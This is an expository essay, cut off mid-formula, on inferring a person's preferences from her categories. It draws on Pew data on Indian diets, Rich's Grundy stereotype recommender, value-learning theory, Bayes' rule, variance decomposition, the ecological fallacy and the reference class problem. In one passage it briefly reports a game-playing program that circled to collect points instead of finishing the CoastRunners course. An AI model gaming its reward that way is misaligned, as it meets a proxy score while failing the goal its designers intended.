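# Inferring What People Want from the Categories They Belong To

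## How a category can stand in for a stated wish

Someone who acts for another person often has to infer what that person wants from a few facts, such as her age, job or religion. For example, an assistant in India might have to order dinner for a guest who is unreachable on a plane and has left no instructions. The assistant knows only that the guest is Hindu, and the kitchen offers lamb or lentils.

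Survey figures help a little. According to Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021), which draws on a large survey of Indian adults, 44% of Hindus say they are vegetarian, against 39% of Indian adults as a whole. Another 39% of Hindus keep some narrower rule: they avoid certain meats, or avoid meat on certain days. Had the guest been a Jain, the assistant could have ordered the lentils with little worry, since 92% of Jains say they are vegetarian. (That figure rests on few people. Pew Research Center's *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets* puts the Jains at 109 of nearly 30,000 respondents.)

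The guest's *preference* is her ranking of the options by how much she wants them, whether or not she has told anyone. A *stated wish* is what she has said she wants, now or in advance. A note on her booking that read "no meat" would be a stated wish, and would solve the assistant's problem. Without one, the assistant falls back on a *category*, a group that some label puts her in.

A category is *coarse* when its members differ a good deal in the preference at issue. "Hindu" is a coarse category for predicting whether someone eats meat, but "Jain" is not. The same category can be coarse for one question and not for another. Only about two-thirds of Jains abstain from root vegetables such as onion and garlic, so a host who knows only that a guest is Jain can't be sure whether to leave them out. Splitting a category sometimes helps. Pew Research Center's *Jewish practices and customs* (2021)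 reports that keeping kosher is nearly universal among Orthodox Jews in the United States and far less common among other Jews there.

A *proxy* is something an observer can see and uses in place of something she cannot see directly. Here the guest's religion is a proxy for her ranking of the menu. Suppose the caterer's database has a field for religion, and ordering software uses that field to pick her tray. The entry in that field is a *proxy label*, a recorded label that a system acts on or learns from in place of what people want.

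The definition of preference leaves out people's reasons. Two guests may both rank lentils above lamb, one because she thinks it wrong to kill animals and the other because she dislikes lamb. The ranking is enough for ordering one dinner, but the assistant would need to know the reason before offering either of them chicken. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more general version of this objection, that preferences fail to capture the content of human values.

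### The inference in five steps

The assistant's reasoning runs through five steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

1. Assign the guest to a category. The assistant may have the label wrong, perhaps from guessing at a surname, or may seize on one label when another fits better.
2. Take that group's pattern of preferences. The figures may be out of date, or come from a different population, or be hearsay.
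3. Project the pattern onto her. A share of 44% easily turns into "Hindus are vegetarian", and even the honest 44% is her own chance only if the assistant knows nothing else that bears on it.
4. Combine the projection with *individual evidence*, meaning evidence that comes from the guest herself, such as her words, choices and history. The assistant may explain away what she once ordered because it does not fit the label.
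5. Act. The likelier guess can still be the wrong order to place, because the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad.

To put the fifth step in numbers, suppose that serving lamb to a vegetarian is twice as bad as serving lentils to someone who would have enjoyed the lamb, and that no narrower dietary rules apply. If the guest has a 44% chance of being vegetarian, ordering lamb has an expected harm of 0.44 × 2 = 0.88, and ordering lentils 0.56 × 1 = 0.56. The assistant should order the lentils even though the guest probably eats meat. Only 18% of Hindus in the East of India say they are vegetarian, compared with 71% in the North. For a guest from the East group, the expected harms are 0.36 for lamb and 0.82 for lentils, so lamb is the better order.

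Several categories can fit the same information, so the choice between them is not automatic. *Stereotypical Reasoning*, a study of the logic of such inferences, gives the example of a reader who meets a tiger in a story and pictures something big, dangerous and striped. The story might equally have called up the reader's assumptions about jungles or India. The paper proposes modeling the choice by measuring the distance between the available information and each stereotype, then selecting the nearest. The resulting inference can still be wrong, since the tiger may turn out to be an albino.

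The same sequence can be used to judge trustworthiness as well as taste. In *Trust beyond reputation*, Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011) proposed that a participant in an online market could judge a stranger by combining the stereotypes that match the stranger's profile, then refining the result with the stranger's own record if there is one.

### Grundy, a librarian built from stereotypes

Elaine Rich, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, built an early program that worked this way, called Grundy. It acted as a librarian, suggesting novels to people it had no record of. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) argued against simply asking people what they like, because a full interview takes too many questions and people are bad at describing themselves.

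A stereotype, in Rich's technical sense, is a set of traits that tend to occur together. Each trait has a value, usually from −5 to 5, and a rating from 0 to 1,000 for how confident the system should be that someone who fits the stereotype has the trait. In the SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for instance, taste for thrills has a value of 5 and a rating of 700, and interest in romance has a value of −5 and a rating of 500.

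A trigger activates a stereotype. Most of Grundy's triggers were words. The program asked each new user to describe themselves in a few single words, and every word it had on file could activate one or more stereotypes. A first name could also be a trigger ("John" activated MAN), as could an answer about television. Grundy classed a user who said he watched none as a NON-TV-PERSON, and so as probably educated and serious, but this trigger had a rating of only 800 because, as Rich noted, he might just be unable to afford a set. One stereotype could also activate another, as SCIENTIST activated EDUCATED-PERSON.

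The most general stereotype, ANY-PERSON, was active for every new user. It supplied middling values for almost every trait, with ratings so low that anything more specific would displace them. Other specific stereotypes also overrode general ones. JEWISH came under RELIGIOUS-PERSON but replaced its high value for piety with a lower one, because Rich took Jews to be less pious than other religious groups. When active stereotypes disagreed on a numerical trait, Grundy averaged their values v weighted by their ratings r (Σrv / Σr) and gave the result a rating that reflected the conflict. For example, one woman had called herself a feminist and an intellectual. FEMINIST alone put her piety at −5 with a rating of 800, but after WOMAN and INTELLECTUAL had contributed, her profile showed −3 with a rating of 423.

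Each entry in a profile also listed the stereotypes behind it, so that Grundy could trace a bad suggestion to its source. Rich prints a session with a user named John Greene, who described himself in thirteen words, including "jewish". From that word Grundy inferred both liberal politics and an interest in religious questions, and it suggested *Earth Angels*, Susan Cahill's book about a girl who almost becomes a nun. Greene did not like the sound of it, so Grundy asked him about its reasons one at a time, starting with those it rated least certain: the depth of the characters, the romance, the politics, and the relationship of man to God. The last was the problem, because Greene had no interest in it. His answer replaced the guess based on the stereotype, but only after one poor suggestion and four questions.

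To test the program, Rich observed 23 people using it. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose from their profiles (72%), and 54 of the 114 it chose at random (47%). The gap is clear, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the stereotypes. A suggestion counted as good if the description appealed to the user, who did not have to read the book. Grundy also used the profile to choose which features of a book to mention, but chose them at random for the random books, so part of the gap may be due to more persuasive descriptions. The profiles also included users' own corrections.

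Rich acknowledged that she had almost no data on which to build the stereotypes, but thought a designer's prejudices would probably still be better than nothing. Grundy therefore adjusted its stereotypes as users confirmed or contradicted them. The MAN stereotype began with high values for enjoying suspense and very fast plots, and both values fell considerably during the trial. Rich explained that she had written the stereotype for adult American men in general, while the men who used the program were intellectuals. The changes made the stereotype more accurate for Grundy's actual users, though presumably less accurate for other men.

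One of Grundy's results shows a kind of error that no adjustment could remove. Its stereotypes predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that all predicted this interest, SCIENTIST, ARTIST and CONTEMPLATIVE, but he told Rich that he was definitely not interested.

Later systems used the same method with less informative labels. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports that the travel agency Orbitz found Macintosh users were 40% more likely than PC users to book a four- or five-star hotel, and began showing them more expensive ones. Language models now do something similar, even though nobody wrote the stereotype down. In the experiments of *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), models more often advised users labeled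 "introverted" to skip a social event.

### Why behaviour is not enough

*Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI system find out what people want from evidence, instead of having a programmer write it in. The hope behind much of this work is that a system could do without categories if it observed someone for long enough, such as by watching the guest at a thousand dinners. One standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. The reward function is a numerical score for how much she values each action in each situation.

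Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine what she wants. They describe her by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her observable behaviour, or policy π, is the result of the two, p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both R and p. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

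Suppose the guest has eaten lentils at all of those thousand dinners. She may like lentils best and choose well, she may not care what she eats and order them out of habit, or she may hate them and always choose what she wants least. All three explanations fit every meal equally well, and we still could not tell which is right after a thousand more dinners.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the third account, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. By that measure, the three accounts above are about as simple as any that fit the guest's behaviour. Reversing both her wants and her way of pursuing them in a sensible account also produces an account that fits the same behaviour and is about as simple. They argue, but do not prove,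 that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. Acting on the wrong account could do serious harm, because whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the record makes his conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible.

People routinely infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which include beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

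Group knowledge can supply some of both, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not make that connection. If nearly all Jains put vegetarian food first, then a Jain who orders lentils every night very probably wants them, and we can set aside the theory that she loathes them. Group knowledge can also inform our assumptions about the planner. In a household where manners require guests to refuse the first offer, a guest's refusal is weak evidence about her appetite. But whoever compiled the figures on Jains had to treat their answers or purchases as a guide to what they wanted, which already assumes that people mostly report and choose in line with their preferences. Using the category to infer what one person wants relies on that assumption and does not prove it.

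De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing beforehand that he hates anchovies makes the mistake more likely. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics about other people can contribute much to value learning. Spotify can use them to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, but they are weak where a wish depends on highly personal circumstances, and useless for unprecedented events. He proposes inferring one value from another instead. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in his bedroom, because a scorpion threatens his health, which he surely values. This inference also starts from a category, the very large one of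 human beings.

### The label as evidence and the label as target

So far the assistant has used the category as evidence. It is trying to get the guest the dinner she wants, and her religion affects how likely she is to want each dish. In symbols, the assistant picks the action a with the highest expected value of u(a, w) given c and e, where w is what the guest wants, c is her category and e is the individual evidence. The category is one input among others, so if she calls from the airport and asks for lamb, e changes and the assistant changes the order.

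A developer can also train a system to predict a label. Suppose the caterer's past records contain a meal type for every guest, which a clerk filled in from the religion field, and a developer trains ordering software to reproduce those entries. Training selects the rule f with the smallest average mismatch between f(x) and y, where x is the information the software receives about a guest and y is the meal type on file. The calculation does not include w, what the guest wants. If a Hindu guest asked for lamb but the clerk entered "vegetarian", a prediction of lamb counts as an error. More records of the same kind would only make the software better at predicting what clerks enter.

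People confuse the two uses because the same database field can serve for either and the results often coincide. The results differ when a system gets good at meeting its target. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners with the score as its target. It never finished the course because it had found a way to collect points by crashing round in circles. The caterer's software would fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the clerk had entered "vegetarian" for every Hindu, the software could match the records perfectly even though, by Pew's figures, 56% of Hindus would not describe themselves as vegetarian.

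## How much a category reveals about its members' preferences

The *base rate* is the share of a whole population that holds a given preference. The base rate of vegetarianism among Indian adults is 39%, so that was the assistant's best estimate of the chance that the guest was vegetarian before it knew her religion. Learning that she was Hindu raised the estimate only to 44%, whereas learning that she was Jain would have raised it to 92%.

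### Bayes' rule for a label

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

P(w | c) = P(w) × P(c | w) / P(c)

Here w is a preference and c is a category. P(w), the base rate, is the share of the population that has the preference, and P(c) is the share that belongs to the category. P(c | w) is the share of people with the preference who belong to the category. The result, P(w | c), is the chance that someone in the category has the preference.

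The fraction P(c | w) / P(c) measures how over-represented the category is among people with the preference. If it equals 1, knowing that someone belongs to the category doesn't change the probability that they have the preference. For Hindus it is 44/39, or about 1.13, so Hindus are about 1.13 times as common among India's vegetarians as among Indian adults. For Jains it is about 2.4.

Bayes' rule is useful when we have records about people with a preference and want to know about people with a label. We don't need it if a survey has asked the same people about both, such as their diet and their religion, because the answer is already in the survey. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, tabulate the race and party of 5.1 million people in North Carolina's public voter file. (Registering with a party is not the same as wanting it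 to win, but they treat it as a reasonable proxy for how people vote.) Suppose a campaign has only the list of registered Democrats, and finds that 47% of them are Black. To find the share of Black voters who are Democrats, which is a different figure, the campaign also needs the Democratic share of all voters (the base rate, 31.7%) and the Black share of all voters (20%). Bayes' rule then gives 0.317 × 0.47 / 0.20, or about 74%, which matches the share in the full file.

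In the same file, how much the label "Hispanic" reveals about a voter's party depends on which party is in question. The label barely helps in guessing whether someone is a Democrat, because 33.2% of Hispanic voters are Democrats, compared with 31.7% of all voters. It is more useful for guessing whether someone is a Republican, because only 18% of Hispanic voters are Republicans, compared with 32% of all voters.

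Applying Bayes' rule to these figures treats the person as a random draw from the population they describe. The guest is on a plane, and Indians who fly are probably richer and more urban than Indian adults in general. If richer Hindus eat more or less meat than other Hindus, 44% is the wrong number for her, even though Pew counted correctly.

### Variation between groups and within them

Many preferences come in degrees, and for these we need a different measure. Suppose that two equally large groups of guests rate a dish from 0 to 100. The first group averages 55 and the second averages 45. Within each group the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the members are within 20 points of their group's average. The averages are 10 points apart, which is half a standard deviation, and statisticians write this as d = 0.5.

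The variance of the ratings is their average squared distance from the overall average. It splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

Y is the rating of a randomly chosen guest and C is her group. E[Y | C] is the average rating in her group, so the first term is the variance of the group averages. Var(Y | C) is the variance of ratings within her group, and the second term averages this over the groups. In the example, each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 50, so the first term is 5², or 25. The second term is 20², or 400. The category therefore explains 25/425, or about 6%, of the variance.

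The general formula for two equal groups follows in the same way. If the standard deviation within each group is σ, the group averages are dσ apart. Each is then dσ/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is d²σ²/4. Adding the variance within groups gives a total of σ² + d²σ²/4. Dividing the variance between groups by this total cancels σ and leaves d²/(d² + 4).

Suppose the assistant has to predict one guest's rating. Without the label, its best prediction is 50 for everyone, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is √425, or 20.6 points. With the label, it predicts 55 or 45, and its typical error is 20 points, which is about 3% lower.

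But another figure for the same two groups sounds much more impressive. If we pick one guest at random from each group, the one from the first group gives the higher rating 64% of the time. The first guest's rating minus the second's has an average of dσ and a standard deviation of √2σ, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The 64% and the 6% are both correct, but a reader who sees only one of them may be misled. The baseline for the 64% is 50%, which is what we would get if the groups were identical. The 64% also reflects only which guest is ahead, not by how much. The prediction error, however, depends on how far off the assistant is, and most of that distance comes from differences between members of the same group.

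The table gives the same calculations for other values of d. The last column shows how often the assistant would be right if it guessed that everyone in the higher group was above the overall average and everyone in the lower group was below it.

| Gap between averages (d) | Variance explained | Member of the higher group outranks member of the lower | Cut in typical error | Right about above or below average |
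| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1% | 56% | 0.5% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% | 3% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 71% | 7% | 66% |
| 1 | 20% | 76% | 11% | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% | 29% | 84% |

For the category to explain half of the variance, the averages have to be two standard deviations apart. In the example, one group would have to average 70 and the other 30.

A label can predict a crowd's average preference very well even when it predicts individual preferences poorly. If a caterer takes 100 random guests from each of the original groups, the guests from the first group will have the higher average more than 99.9% of the time, because individual differences mostly cancel out. So the caterer can reasonably order more of the dish for an event where most guests belong to the first group, even though a waiter has little reason to assume that any particular guest wants it.

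The variance of a yes-or-no preference can be split in the same way. If a share p of people hold the preference, the variance is p(1 − p). In North Carolina, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters register as Democrats, a gap of 54 points, but race explains only about 21% of the variance in Democratic registration. Most of the variance remains within racial groups because about a fifth of White voters are registered as Democrats and about a quarter of Black voters are not, and because so many of the state's voters are White.

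The share of variance can therefore be a misleading guide to a small group. If Jains are about as rare in the population as they were in Pew's survey, then knowing whether each Indian adult is a Jain explains only about 0.4% of the variance in vegetarianism. A developer who ranked database fields by variance explained might delete that one. But if a guest is a Jain, the label makes it very likely that she is vegetarian. When we are serving one person and know her category, the relevant figure is P(w | c) for that category.

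### When a label changes the decision

A label can be informative and still make no difference to what we should do. Suppose that 70% of one group and 90% of another prefer option A to option B, and that both mistakes are equally bad. The best guess is A for members of either group. If the groups are equally large, someone who always guesses A is right 80% of the time, and learning each person's group does not raise that figure at all. It only makes him more confident about some people and less confident about others. (The change in confidence can matter if he has a third option, such as asking.)

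To see when the label does matter, let p be the chance that the person wants A. Let k_A be the harm of giving A to someone who wants B, and k_B the harm of giving B to someone who wants A. Giving A has an expected harm of (1 − p) × k_A, and giving B has an expected harm of p × k_B. So A is the better choice when

p > k_A / (k_A + k_B)

The label can change the decision only if some groups fall above this threshold and others below it. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the label matters only if the groups' majorities prefer different options. If wrongly giving A is four times as bad as wrongly giving B, the threshold is 80%, which is between the two groups' percentages. Members of the 90% group should then get A, and members of the 70% group should get B, even though most people in both groups prefer A. If k_B is 1, the expected harm without the label is 0.8 whichever option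 we choose. With the label, it is 0.4 for the 90% group and 0.7 for the 70% group, or 0.55 on average.

In the dinner example, given the harms assumed there, lentils are the better order whenever the chance that the guest is vegetarian is above one-third. That chance is above one-third for an Indian adult of unknown religion, a Hindu and a Jain, so the assistant could have ordered correctly without considering her religion. Her region did matter, because the chance is above one-third for Hindus in the North but below it for Hindus in the East.

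When there are more than two options and all mistakes are equally bad, the best guess is the most common preference in the group. In North Carolina's voter file, the most common registration overall is "unaffiliated", at 35.8%, so guessing that for every voter would be right about 36% of the time. Knowing each voter's race raises this to about 49%, because the best guess becomes Republican for White voters, Democrat for Black voters and unaffiliated for everyone else.

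### What people know about groups

All of this assumes we have the correct figures for each group, but people who guess from a stereotype usually have none. In *Who Likes What?* (2025), De Deyne and Perfors tested how large the differences between some familiar groups are and how well people know those differences.

In their first study, 505 students in Australia, 310 women and 195 men, rated how much they liked 300 items in 12 domains, including fruit, colours, sports, professions and values. Students dragged the 25 items in each domain onto a scale from strong dislike to strong like. Women's and men's ratings differed significantly on 122 items, or about 41%. The share ranged from 24% of personal qualities to 76% of pastimes. For example, women gave higher ratings to knitting and pink, and men to video games and bananas. De Deyne and Perfors measured the size of each difference by the chance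 that a random member of one group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other, the same measure as the 64% above. The difference was both significant and large enough to be worth noticing on 97 items, but they classed most of these differences as small.

Extraversion revealed less about preferences. Introverts and extraverts differed on only 11% of the items, mostly pastimes and personal qualities, and all but one of these differences were small. They did not differ significantly on any colour, vegetable, vehicle or value.

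Students also agreed a good deal in ways that had nothing to do with either label. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.49. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is positive when two things tend to go up together.) So an item's overall popularity is a useful guide to whether a student likes it, even before we know anything about her.

In the second study, the same students guessed which group liked each item more. About half of them compared men with women, and the rest compared introverts with extraverts. On gender, women were right 66.4% of the time and men 64%. On extraversion, both introverts and extraverts were right a little under 60% of the time. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The students did better on items where the real difference between the groups was larger.

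These scores measure knowledge of groups. A guess that women like pink more than men do counted as correct if the women's average was higher, regardless of how many women disliked pink. Someone who knew the direction of every difference would have scored 100% but could still have been bad at predicting what a particular woman likes. With a gap of d = 0.5, someone who knows both groups' averages exactly can correctly guess whether a person is above or below the overall average only 60% of the time.

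It is also hard to tell from the scores how accurate people's stereotypes are. The scores included all 300 items, even though men and women did not differ significantly on most of them, and for many of those the "correct" answer may have been a matter of chance. That probably makes the students look less knowledgeable than they were. But they were guessing about young students much like themselves and had just rated the same items, so they might do worse with less familiar groups.

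On about 20% of the items, students agreed about which group liked the item more, but the real difference was negligible or went the other way. For example, both men and women thought that women would prefer magenta, but men rated it higher. Women thought that women would prefer apples, but men liked them more. Everyone expected extraverts to like nursing more as a profession, but introverts liked it just as much. Men and women shared most of the mistaken beliefs about gender, so asking a second person would often have confirmed the mistake.

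De Deyne and Perfors tentatively suggest that some students were judging by association. For 197 of the items, earlier ratings of how masculine or feminine each word seems had a correlation of about 0.9 with the students' guesses and 0.70 with the real differences in preference. If so, a student asked whether women like magenta was partly answering the easier question of whether magenta seems feminine.

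### Figures about places and claims about people

Someone who ignores stereotypes and uses only data can still get a group's preferences wrong if the data describe places and the conclusion is about people. This mistake is called the *ecological fallacy*. The best-known demonstration is about literacy rather than a preference, but the same reasoning applies.

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used data from the 1930 United States census on 97 million people aged ten and over. Among the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. But across the nine Census Bureau regions, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. Across the states it was −0.46 (Robinson reported −0.526 because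 he used the wrong data). The regional and state correlations were negative because immigrants tended to settle in places where the natives were more literate. Someone who saw only the regional figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely than natives to be literate.

The individual figures are also an example of a label that reveals little. Illiteracy was three times as common among the foreign-born, but with a correlation of 0.118, being foreign-born explained only 1.4% of the variance in illiteracy (0.118²). The best guess about any one person, immigrant or native, was that she could read.

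Robinson explains that the totals for two traits in a place do not determine how many people have both. In New England, about 76,000 residents were Black and 244,000 were illiterate, out of 6.7 million. Those totals are consistent with every Black resident being illiterate or with none being illiterate. About 4,000 Black residents were in fact illiterate, a number we can learn only from records that give each person's race and literacy together.

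He also derived an equation that connects the correlations. With the terms rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

X and Y are the two characteristics, here foreign birth and illiteracy. Their correlation is r across all individuals and r_e across areas, and r_w is their average correlation among individuals within the same area. η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variance in X and in Y that lie between areas. These are the between-group shares from the earlier calculation, with areas as the groups.

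If most of the variation in two characteristics is among people in the same area, the correlation across areas (r_e) has little influence on the correlation across individuals (r). For example, if 6% of the variance in each characteristic lies between areas, then r = 0.06 × r_e + 0.94 × r_w, where r_w is the correlation within areas. Even a strong negative r_e, such as −0.619, would subtract only 0.04 from r, and a modest positive r_w would outweigh it.

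Correlations across areas can mislead even when they have the right sign. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states, and 0.946 across the nine regions. Grouping the same people into larger areas usually makes the correlation stronger.

Robinson made the problem famous, but Hubert and Wainer, quoted in Gelman's *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace it to an earlier article by E. L. Thorndike, from 1939. Researchers largely gave up on area data after Robinson's paper, according to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, partly because large surveys had begun to provide an alternative.

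The same reversal occurs with attitudes. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, discusses one paper's finding that more religious nations tend to be less satisfied with life (a correlation of −0.50). Among individuals, more religious people tend to be more satisfied.

Pew's figures on Hindus and Jains link religion to diet for each person, because every respondent reported both. A food delivery company might have only each district's sales and religious make-up. If districts with more Jains bought more lamb, that would not show that Jains eat lamb, since they might just live near other people who can afford it.

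Where people live also matters. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the 1930 census and found that the mix of people in each state could not explain the differences in illiteracy between states. Once the models allowed for those differences, race and birthplace were considerably less strongly associated with illiteracy. Laws that segregated schools had strong effects, especially on Black residents. So the chance that someone in a given category was illiterate depended on where she lived, just as the chance that a Hindu is vegetarian depends on her region.

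### When data about places do support claims about people

Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, takes Robinson's lesson to be that area data can reveal individual associations only in very rare situations. Kuriwaki and McCartan state a condition under which such data can reveal them. Their example is George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. He did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in North Carolina, where a naive observer might have concluded that Black voters favoured him. In a survey of that election, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him.

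For each county, let X be the Black share of voters and Y the share of all voters who chose Wallace. Let B₁ be his share among Black voters and B₂ his share among everyone else. Then

Y = B₁X + B₂(1 − X)

Public records give X and Y, so each county has one equation with two unknowns. The traditional solution is to plot Y against X for all counties, fit a straight line, and extend it to an imaginary county where everyone is Black. The height of the line at that point is the estimate of B₁.

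This works if B₁ and B₂ do not vary systematically with X, which means that a group's average preference must not depend on how common the group is locally. In North Carolina, White voters supported Wallace more strongly where they had more Black neighbours, which violated this condition and made the line rise.

Kuriwaki and McCartan's version of the condition is less strict, because it compares only places that are alike in other recorded ways:

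E[B | Z, X, N] = E[B | Z]

B stands for the local group averages (here B₁ and B₂), Z for recorded features of the place, such as income or distance from a city, N for the number of people there, and E for the expected value. The condition is that once we know Z, learning the group's local share (X) or the size of the place does not change the group averages we expect. If this holds, and X still varies enough among similar places, area data can give a correct estimate of each group's average. But nobody can check the condition from the area data alone, because they do not contain B.

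North Carolina's modern voter file records each person's race and party, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could use it to check the estimates. They gave several statistical methods only the totals for 2,465 precincts and compared the results with the true figures. The real gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration is 54 points, but a widely used method developed by the political scientist Gary King estimated 72. A newer method that accounted for local education, age, income, population density and distance from a city or university reduced the error by 6 points but still overestimated the gap. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate.

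A second test used ballots from 63 congressional districts to see how many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters also chose the Republican congressman. The straight-line method estimated 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose the congressman. Most of the other methods also underestimated how many people split their votes.

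In both tests, the area data made a category look more revealing than it was. The data overstated how far apart Black and White voters were and how loyal each candidate's supporters were to the party. This may not happen with every preference, but it is a reason for caution wherever people with similar preferences live near one another.

Area data are of little use for some categories, even if the condition holds. Nearly every district is about half women, so the share of women varies too little between districts to estimate how women and men differ. De Deyne and Perfors found that men like magenta more than women do, but they had to ask people individually.

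## Which category to use when a person belongs to many

Everyone belongs to many categories. The guest on the plane is a Hindu, but she may also come from eastern India, have a degree and belong to a yoga society. The category whose statistics we apply to her is her *reference class*. The *reference class problem* is that different reference classes often give different answers, and the statistics don't determine which one to use.

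Suppose the assistant knows that 18% of Hindus in the East say they are vegetarian, and that a survey of the yoga society's Hindu members across India put the share at 80%. Nobody has measured the share among members who live in the East. If those members are a small part of both groups, both figures could be right whether all of them are vegetarian or none are. Given the harms assumed earlier, the assistant would order lamb if it used the first figure and lentils if it used the second.

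An extra assumption would break the tie. Suppose that living in the East has nothing to do with joining the society, both among Hindus who are vegetarian and among those who are not. Then we can multiply the odds from the two groups and divide by the odds for Hindus in general:

(18/82) × (80/20) / (44/56) ≈ 1.12

Odds of 1.12 to 1 are a probability of 53%, so the assistant should order lentils. But neither survey supports the assumption. Perhaps the society's branches in the East are mostly social clubs, whose members eat what their neighbours eat.

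Philosophers used to see this mainly as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of some class in which a thing happens. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance. If a probability is a degree of confidence and any consistent set of confidences is acceptable, there is no class to choose, but the assistant may then be 99% confident that the guest is vegetarian for no reason at all, which is a poor guide to ordering dinner. If its confidence has to fit the known frequencies, the assistant must again decide which frequencies to use.

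Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. The guest's chance of being vegetarian is 18% given one fact and 80% given another, and we need not look for a single true figure. He concedes that we still have to decide which figure to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that a doctor who treats a patient's risk as her own degree of belief still needs to know which objective facts should constrain that belief.

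Many philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach, have held that we may not draw an inference when two classes conflict and we have no good figures for their overlap. Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. An assistant that has to order something for a person in both classes must infer what that person wants, so it needs Thorn to be right. But his reply does not remove Hájek's difficulty, because if nobody has surveyed the overlap, any figure for it depends on an assumption about how the two classes combine.

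### The trouble with the narrowest group

A natural rule is to use the narrowest group that fits the person. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian. If 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, but 35.7% of those aged 32 do, the second figure is the better estimate of the chance that Roland smokes. Thorn gives a general argument for the rule. If we must assign the same probability to everyone who shares all of Roland's known characteristics, the share of smokers in that group gives the smallest average squared error.

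But we rarely know that share. A narrower group has fewer members, so a survey reaches fewer of them. If we add enough facts about Roland, he will be the only member left. John Venn, who wrote about the problem in the nineteenth century, said that statisticians ignore very narrow classes for a practical rather than a theoretical reason, since their science deals in averages of large numbers.

We may therefore have a precise figure for a broad group and only a rough range for a narrow one. Kyburg and Teng proposed using the broad group's figure if it falls within the narrow group's range, and otherwise using the range. Wallmann objects that a tiny change in the figures can then greatly change the answer. For example, if the narrow group's range is 20% to 60%, a broad figure of 20% gives an answer of 20%, but a broad figure of 19% gives an answer of "between 20% and 60%".

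He also repeats Stone's example of a company that fills urns with balls, 51% of them red. In its Taiwan division, the share of red balls is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Kyburg and Teng's rule gives a 51% chance of drawing red from a Taiwanese urn, even though almost all of that range is below 50%.

Thorn's own method is to consider every possible subset of the broad group that is the same size as the narrow one. Since nearly all of these subsets resemble the broad group, evidence about the narrow group barely changes the estimate. In one of Wallmann's calculations, a quarter of a group of 1,000 people have some trait, and the evidence about a subgroup of 100 shows only that between 20% and 40% of them have it. Thorn's method gives an estimate of 25.7% for the subgroup, which stays the same if the upper limit rises to 100%.

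Wallmann replies that the groups people use in practice are not arbitrary subsets. We classify people by age, sex or education because we expect these to make a difference, and smoking rates do vary a lot with all three. He would start from how much such groups typically differ, and then update on the sample from the narrow group. The broad group's figure strongly influences the estimate when that sample is small, and influences it less as the sample grows. He leaves open how to measure the typical difference, but if a survey covers many groups, statisticians can estimate it from the same data.

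### Partial pooling

Gelman and Hill, in *Multilevel linear models*, explain the method with 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. If an analyst takes each county's own average, Lac Qui Parle County comes out highest, but on the evidence of only two houses. In general, this approach makes small groups look more extreme than they are. If she uses the state average for every county, she loses the differences she was looking for. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between the two:

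estimate = n/(n + k) × narrow mean + k/(n + k) × broad mean

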